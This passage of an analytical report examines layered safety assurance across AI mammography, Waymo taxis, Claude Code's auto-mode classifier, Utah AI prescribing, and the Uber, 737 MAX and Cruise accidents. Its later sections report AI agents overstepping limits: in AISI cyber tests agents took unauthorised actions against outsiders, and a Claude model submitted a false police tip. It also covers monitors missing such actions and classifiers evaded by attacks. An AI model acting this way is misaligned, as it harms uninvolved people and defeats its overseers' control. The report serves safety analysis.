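The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, which is a reason to save second readings for the women most likely to need them.

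| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was probably not due to chance. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher, so they could conclude that the new arrangement was acceptable on this measure, but not that it was better.

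Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. If the usual practice takes two readings per examination, that cut leaves about 1.1, so a single radiologist must have read roughly nine in ten of the AI-supported examinations.

Based on the published rates, screening caught about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. AI-supported screening therefore found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from serious illness, but others may have had tumours that grew too slowly ever to need treatment. Gommers and colleagues found fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against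 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but showing that the arrangement saves lives would take much longer.

### Why the arrangement may have worked

Several features could explain the result. Second readings went to the examinations most likely to contain a cancer. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to things they would have overlooked. The high-risk examinations also contained more cancers, and Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss fewer targets in visual searches when targets are common. A radiologist read every examination, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

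The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it cannot separate these effects. Separating them would require more groups, such as one in which the AI chose the number of readers but marked nothing.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human and AI layers more separate. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the examination went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than two radiologists alone. This arrangement doesn't reduce the number of first readings, but the AI's result cannot mislead the radiologists during them.

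In the mammography trial, by contrast, one AI error could weaken two layers. If the software underrated a tumour, it might leave the tumour unmarked and also send the images to only one radiologist, who had been told that cancer was unlikely. The arrangement performed well in the trial even with any such cases included, but it might perform less well in another hospital.

Researchers who tested Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service found a problem of this kind. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system caught 54.1% of cancers on 115,973 stored mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the score at which the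 system flagged an examination. If scores drifted downwards under the Swedish arrangement, fewer women would get a second reader, possibly without anyone noticing. A hospital could at least track the share of examinations the software sends to two radiologists.

### What remote staff can do for a driverless taxi

Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, but a car can contact a remote employee when it encounters something unusual. Waymo says this gives the car more information about its surroundings. The employee might confirm that a lane is closed, while the software continues to drive.

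A remote assistant has a narrower job than the shuttle's supervisor, who can stop a vehicle on her own initiative. Both are too slow to help when a pedestrian steps out just ahead. A remote assistant is also unlikely to help if the perception network misses a pedestrian, because the car then has nothing to trigger a request for assistance.

Waymo's published crash data do not include the number of requests for help. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of its rival Cruise, said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant could serve about 33 cars, but only if their requests were spread evenly over time.

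Layers of assurance do not always fail independently. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for a person to confirm first. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut increased the cars' need for help and overloaded the people who gave it.

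### Crash rates and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
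| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404. The improvement was smaller for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another (88 against 169), perhaps because careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind.

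The benchmark comes from police records and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and leaves out freeways. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

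A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing claims from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims for human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. According to Waymo, its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Nobody has comparable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, so their crash rate is harder to estimate.

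### The company's analysis and the regulator's data

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency requires reports of even very minor crashes. In 41% of the crashes in Waymo's analysis of vehicle collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Outsiders can check Waymo's counts against NHTSA's published reports, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which Waymo supplies. Waymo's researchers also chose and adjusted the benchmark for that rate.

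Waymo publishes the files needed to repeat its crash-rate calculations, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a journal paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sets out the methods and covers the first 56.7 million miles. But Waymo is assessing its own product, and some of its choices affect the results. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data do not count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes a crash in which a Waymo taxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other.

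Recalls can reveal faults that a low crash rate hides. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025, it announced another software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Crash statistics don't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or other near misses, including any in which a remote assistant prevented a crash.

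The record is also too short to establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. At the American rate that Bloomfield and Rushby gave, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles. They would have a roughly 6% chance of having none, so even a record with no fatal accidents would be fairly weak evidence of a lower rate.

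Software updates make this worse. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because, it explains, dividing them would leave too little data for each. Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so crash data would soon show if the release was no better than they are. But they would have had only two serious ones and could easily have had none, so a release with no serious crashes might be no safer. For the rarest harms, passengers in the latest release depend on Waymo's pre-release testing and on the assumption that the release resembles earlier ones.

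A crash rate also cannot show how much of the safety came from the networks, the guards around them or the choice of roads. If Waymo retrained its perception network and the guards became less effective, as in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations, the crash rate would reflect the change only after enough crashes had occurred.

### How often programmers say yes

Anthropic's Claude Code is a software agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude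 Code* (2026).

Approval rates are a poor measure of how carefully users review commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones has an approval rate of 99.9%, while a user who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, or that the agent proposed fewer commands they disliked.

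Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, but they may have rejected plans for being clumsy without considering safety. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, which is more revealing because those sessions had no human layer from the start.

Anthropic directly tested users' attention to permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work in a prepared coding environment. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

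| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is broadly consistent with research on monitoring.

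These counts are unusually useful because they show how both layers handled the same commands. At their average rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught six. Adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a safety case could claim hardly any credit for it.

The testers were not risking their own code, and programmers protecting a real database may be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Its data from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and an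 AI model graded the harm. Both figures also exclude any harmful session that the safety software failed to flag.

Auto mode replaces a tired person with another learned component, a classifier, which also makes mistakes. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier initially missed 12% of attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the user has to approve actions manually again. People therefore take over in the sessions that are hardest for the classifier to handle.

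Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This may be consistent with the experiment, because a programmer may read one important change a day far more carefully than the fiftieth routine request, though the experiment did not test this.

### Reducing physicians' review in Utah

In Utah, an app from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physicians' review becomes lighter in three stages:

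- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Its structure resembles the staged deployment that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for vehicles. The company's legal responsibility does not decrease as the physicians' role does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI's outputs.

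The biggest change comes between the first two stages, when the physician's review moves from before the prescription to after it. The physician can then no longer stop a prescription, only correct it, perhaps once the patient has started treatment. A day's delay is usually tolerable for an acne cream but would be more dangerous for a blood thinner. Another company in Utah, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including some blood thinners. For blood thinners, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and refer the patient to a physician if there were any.

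The state has to decide what evidence justifies each reduction in physician review. So far, the main measure has been how often physicians agree with the AI. Nolla reports over 96% agreement with its treatment recommendations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy required a third company, Legion, to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

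The first pass mark allows four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with a system 3% of the time in the long run, it has about a 13% chance of passing. It would almost certainly miss the second pass mark, but by then patients would have received prescriptions that no physician had checked beforehand.

Agreement rates also depend on how they are counted. In Doctronic's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information, and counting approval by either physician raises the figure to 97%. Neither figure would meet Legion's first pass mark. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's physicians also judged 31% of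 the AI's clinical referrals to a physician overcautious, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, these results will apply only to the earlier version.

Even perfect agreement between the AI and physicians would not prove that the prescriptions were right. Experiments on automation bias suggest that physicians who see the AI's answer first may accept some of its mistakes. The AI and a physician can also make the same error if both rely on a record of the drugs a patient has collected, which does not show a recent blood test or a new kidney problem. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, but the state kept it running and set up a joint working group with the board.

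A better test of Nolla's system would follow patients and record side effects, whether their skin improved, and how often a physician later found that the problem wasn't acne. It would also track what happened to people the app turned away, and compare the app's users with similar patients who saw a physician. People who choose to get a prescription from an app may differ from other patients, as the state's AI office recognised in Doctronic's case. Rare harms would still be hard to find. If none of the 500 patients in the second stage had a serious reaction, researchers could conclude with 99% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 110.

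The pilot could also measure how well physicians catch the AI's errors before it removes their oversight. In the first stage, some physicians could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and others could receive a few deliberately wrong recommendations that never reached a patient. If the physicians caught most of the errors, their agreement with the AI would be some evidence that it was ready to work without them, but withdrawing them would remove real protection. Their agreement would be poor evidence if they missed most of the errors, though little protection would then be lost by withdrawing them.

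## What accident and incident investigations found between the layers

Crash rates and agreement rates show how well a whole system performs, but they seldom show which layer produced the result. Accident investigators can often determine this because they have recorded data, design documents and witnesses, and can trace a single event through every layer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this without assigning fault or legal liability, which it leaves to the courts.

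### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the protections that might have saved her: the driving software, Volvo's own emergency brake, the operator, and the managers who supervised operators.

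The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. With firm braking, the car could have stopped in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
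| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It treated "other" objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later steering around her was no longer possible.

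The software's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so it depended on the operator to handle them. Uber trained operators for this hazard on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to let the software verify the hazard or the operator take over, but the operator got no alert when it began.

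If braking within Uber's limits could still avoid a collision after the delay, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took 2.7 seconds on average to respond.

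Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. According to the NTSB's figures, the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 miles an hour. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour.

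### The brake Uber switched off

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems.

These were real engineering problems, but Uber did not fully replace the protection it had removed. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its emergency brake avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the brake might have performed worse in the actual crash. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was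 driving.

### The operator and her managers

Uber expected the operator to watch the road with her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. Video shows that she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Content providers' records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

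The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In a test at the same spot four days after the crash, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague dressed like the victim from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at 45 miles an hour.

Uber had no good evidence that its operators would be attentive, and it had warning signs that some were not. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment suggests that uneventful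 driving is poor preparation for an emergency.

In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded unusual events, which a new tablet had made easier. The change let Uber run more cars but removed a colleague who might have noticed the driver watching television. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

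The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although this operator had a real chance to prevent the death.

### The pilots' assumed response on the Boeing 737 MAX

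Uber told its operators that they were the safety layer. Boeing 737 MAX pilots were not told this about their own role, even though an assumption in a safety assessment left them to manage much of the risk.

Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. MCAS, the system involved, was conventional software with no machine learning. Boeing had added it to improve the aircraft's handling when the nose was very high. It moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both accidents the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Littlewood and Rushby warn that guards can fail this way, by acting when there is no danger.

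Aviation engineers rate a failure by its likely effects, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. The usual guidance allows a major failure at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion.

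This rating depended on pilots responding correctly almost every time. If MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashed whenever the pilots responded badly, they could respond badly to only one in 10,000 such activations without exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures. Demonstrating that with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulator trials without a bad response. Nobody had to write this requirement down or test it, because the hazard rating already assumed that the pilots would respond correctly.

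Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it reproduced only the movement of the tail and not the sensor failure that might cause it, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In the accidents, the faulty reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. One bad sensor therefore created the danger and made it harder for the pilots to understand. A reliability figure from the simpler test would have overstated how reliably pilots respond to the real failure, just as doctors' average accuracy overstates their accuracy on the cases that AI gets wrong.

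AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB chairman, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

Boeing had some evidence that pilots might not respond to an unintended MCAS activation as quickly as it assumed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Certification guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far at low speeds but did not raise the hazard rating.

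The Indonesian aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor. The human layer had worked on that flight, but the next crew did not learn how.

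The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time they show a steep angle, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### Cruise's driverless taxi in San Francisco, 2023

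On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing a junction and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, and stopped. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise published both sets of findings in January 2024.

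Exponent found that the taxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary car obstructs traffic and may be hit again. With a person underneath, the car should have stayed where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software did not correctly classify or track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and not driven on without checking.

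The manoeuvre was meant to be the safe fallback, but it depended on the software's interpretation of the crash. A guard that uses the planner's world model has the same weakness. Philip Koopman (2024), an automated-vehicle safety engineer, argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry's usual fallback strategy was inadequate for complicated situations like this one. Cruise's remote staff could not prevent the dragging because it was over within seconds.

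The outermost layer, government oversight, depended on Cruise to explain what had happened. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel. In meetings that day, Cruise played video of the crash to regulators but did not tell them about the dragging. Staff relied on the video to show the dragging, but poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA, also left the dragging out.

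Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that conclusion deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

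California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The technical fault might have led only to a recall if Cruise had described it fully on the first day. Cruise's incomplete account, whether or not deliberate, delayed action by state regulators, the one layer that could have taken the other cars off the road.

### Cyber tests with AI agents, 2026

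In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well software agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

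Several limits that might have prevented this were absent:

- The agents had open access to the internet, so that they could download tools.
- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so that it could measure the models' full abilities.
- The instructions did not forbid the agents to involve people outside the test.
- Nobody had set up monitoring designed to follow the runs as they happened.

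In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain why agents exceeded their limits, because they also did so in some correctly configured runs.

AISI tested with the filters off because otherwise it would have measured the filters as well as the model. It also allowed open internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes. But with the other limits gone, AISI was relying heavily on the models' training to keep them within the task. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

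AISI had isolated the agents from its other internal systems, but no agent tried to break through that barrier, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong the barrier was.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect it until the morning of 28 July, when it picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Outsiders provided much of the remaining protection. A volunteer who maintained a public software project rejected a harmful contribution, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code examined it in an isolated environment. Neither had agreed to help keep a government test safe. AISI admitted that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

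AISI is now adding detailed network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and staff will have to justify internet access for each test. It is also checking that each task can be solved as intended. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Hobbs and colleagues apply the same requirement to a guard by leaving the learned controller out of the guard's safety proof.

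### Actions that nobody noticed for months

Anthropic found problems in its own tests much later. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model therefore had to judge for itself whether a form was harmless.

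An ordinary spam filter stopped Claude's false tip from reaching the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, and then found that the website had never forwarded it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic had discovered the tip in its logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the tip was submitted and nine days before Anthropic told the police. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent most of those 81 days pursuing a witness who did not exist.

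The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved government websites, and Anthropic notified the agencies concerned. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

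Searching old records can miss incidents too. Earlier in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cyber tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. The search missed a fourth, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

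Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models and might overlook the same things they did. By the end of August, Anthropic had also introduced real-time blocking that alerts a person, one of the changes described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

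### Where the gaps recur

The table compares the cases by four weaknesses: an untested assumption, a safeguard that was missing or removed, a late warning, and nobody in charge of safety for the whole system.

| Case | Untested assumption | Missing or removed safeguard | Warning | Responsibility for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Operators would keep watching the road | Volvo's emergency brake and a second crew member | 0.2 seconds before impact | No dedicated safety manager |
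| 737 MAX | Pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault | A comparison between two sensors | Several alerts at once, none of which identified MCAS | Documents did not assess MCAS as a whole |
| Cruise | Software would correctly interpret a collision | Nothing stopped the taxi from moving with a person underneath | None before it moved | More than 100 staff knew of the dragging, but nobody ensured that regulators did |
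| AISI's test | Trained models would stay within the task | Cyber filters, network limits and live monitoring | Up to three days after the activity began | AISI was in charge, but nobody was watching the runs |
| False police tip | General instructions would be enough | A rule about submitting forms | 72 days afterwards | Anthropic was in charge, but did not know |

The clearest pattern is that, in each case, people relied on a layer to handle a situation in which they had not tested it well enough. Uber knew how its software drove, and Boeing knew how pilots handled an isolated movement of the tail, but neither had shown that the person could cope with the failures the system would pass on. This is the same mistake as giving the shuttle's supervisor credit for errors that the guard would have caught anyway.

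People often had a good reason to remove a safeguard. Uber wanted to avoid conflicting brake commands, and AISI wanted an accurate measurement. The mistake was to treat the removal as a technical change without working out which layer would now have to control the risk. If Uber had recorded that the operator was replacing an automatic brake, someone might have asked how often she would brake in time.

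Warnings came late for different reasons. Uber's software delayed its alert by design, while Anthropic had the evidence in its logs but had not looked for it. A faster alarm would have helped Anthropic, but it would have done little for a taxi whose software had misidentified the collision and so would not have triggered one.

The lack of an owner is the weakest of the four patterns. Uber fits it well, but Boeing was responsible for the whole aircraft and AISI for its whole test. Both lacked a person or team that checked each layer's assumptions about the others. Naming one accountable company, as British law does for self-driving vehicles, gives that company a reason to check these assumptions but does not ensure that anyone does.

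### Hindsight and selection

All of this looks more obvious after an accident. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events with several possible outcomes. Those who were told how an event had ended judged that outcome more likely than those who were not, and were largely unaware that this had influenced them. An investigator who knows that a pedestrian died may find the danger of an inattentive operator more obvious than it seemed to Uber's managers, whose cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

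Part of the pattern is also unavoidable. An accident happens only if every layer that could have prevented it fails, so investigators will always find that all of those layers failed, even if each was well designed and the failures coincided by chance.

A more serious problem is that nobody has examined the systems that did not crash in the same detail. If nine in ten projects with a fatal accident had relied on an untested assumption about a person, but so had nine in ten accident-free projects, we could not use that reliance to identify the dangerous projects. These accidents are also famous partly because they make good lessons about layers. A brake failure caused by a cracked pipe teaches less about supervision, and fewer people outside engineering hear about it.

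Evidence that existed before an accident is not a product of hindsight. Six years before the first crash, Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and Uber had dismissed nine operators over phone use before the woman died. Tests done after an accident can also help if they could have supported either conclusion. The police might have found that the road was too dark for any driver to see the woman in time, which would have largely cleared the operator.

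The objection is stronger against the criticism of AISI. Other evaluators also gave models internet access and switched off filters, and AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. Critics who now call the risk obvious should be able to name someone who warned of it in time. But selection is less of a problem for the AI incidents, because AISI and Anthropic reported how many runs or transcripts they examined. Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, which gives at least a rough frequency under those test conditions, while a single crash can't give one. The figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, where the filters are on and most tasks are quite different.

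Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test driving could easily have missed the exact sequence of events. Its engineers could still have asked in advance the more general question of what the car should do after a collision if it cannot identify what it has hit.

Investigators also see some layers in more detail than others. Uber's camera let the NTSB count 23 downward glances by the operator in the last three minutes of the drive, but no camera recorded the discussions in which managers decided that one operator was enough. Investigators can easily end up with much more precise evidence about the person nearest the accident than about the people who gave her the job.

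A fairer test would examine many projects before anything went wrong, record which ones relied on untested assumptions or had removed safeguards, and then compare their later safety records. Serious accidents are too rare to give a quick answer, so researchers would also have to count near misses. They would depend on companies to report these, and the companies with the weakest safety management might report the fewest.

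## Outside reviews of safety cases and interviews with practitioners

Reviewers can look for gaps between layers before an accident or near miss occurs. They read the safety case, work out what each layer assumes about the others, and ask what evidence supports each assumption. Outside reviewers have an advantage because the people who wrote the case have often spent months collecting reasons to believe it. That makes the writers prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already thinks.

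### How to look for flaws in a safety case

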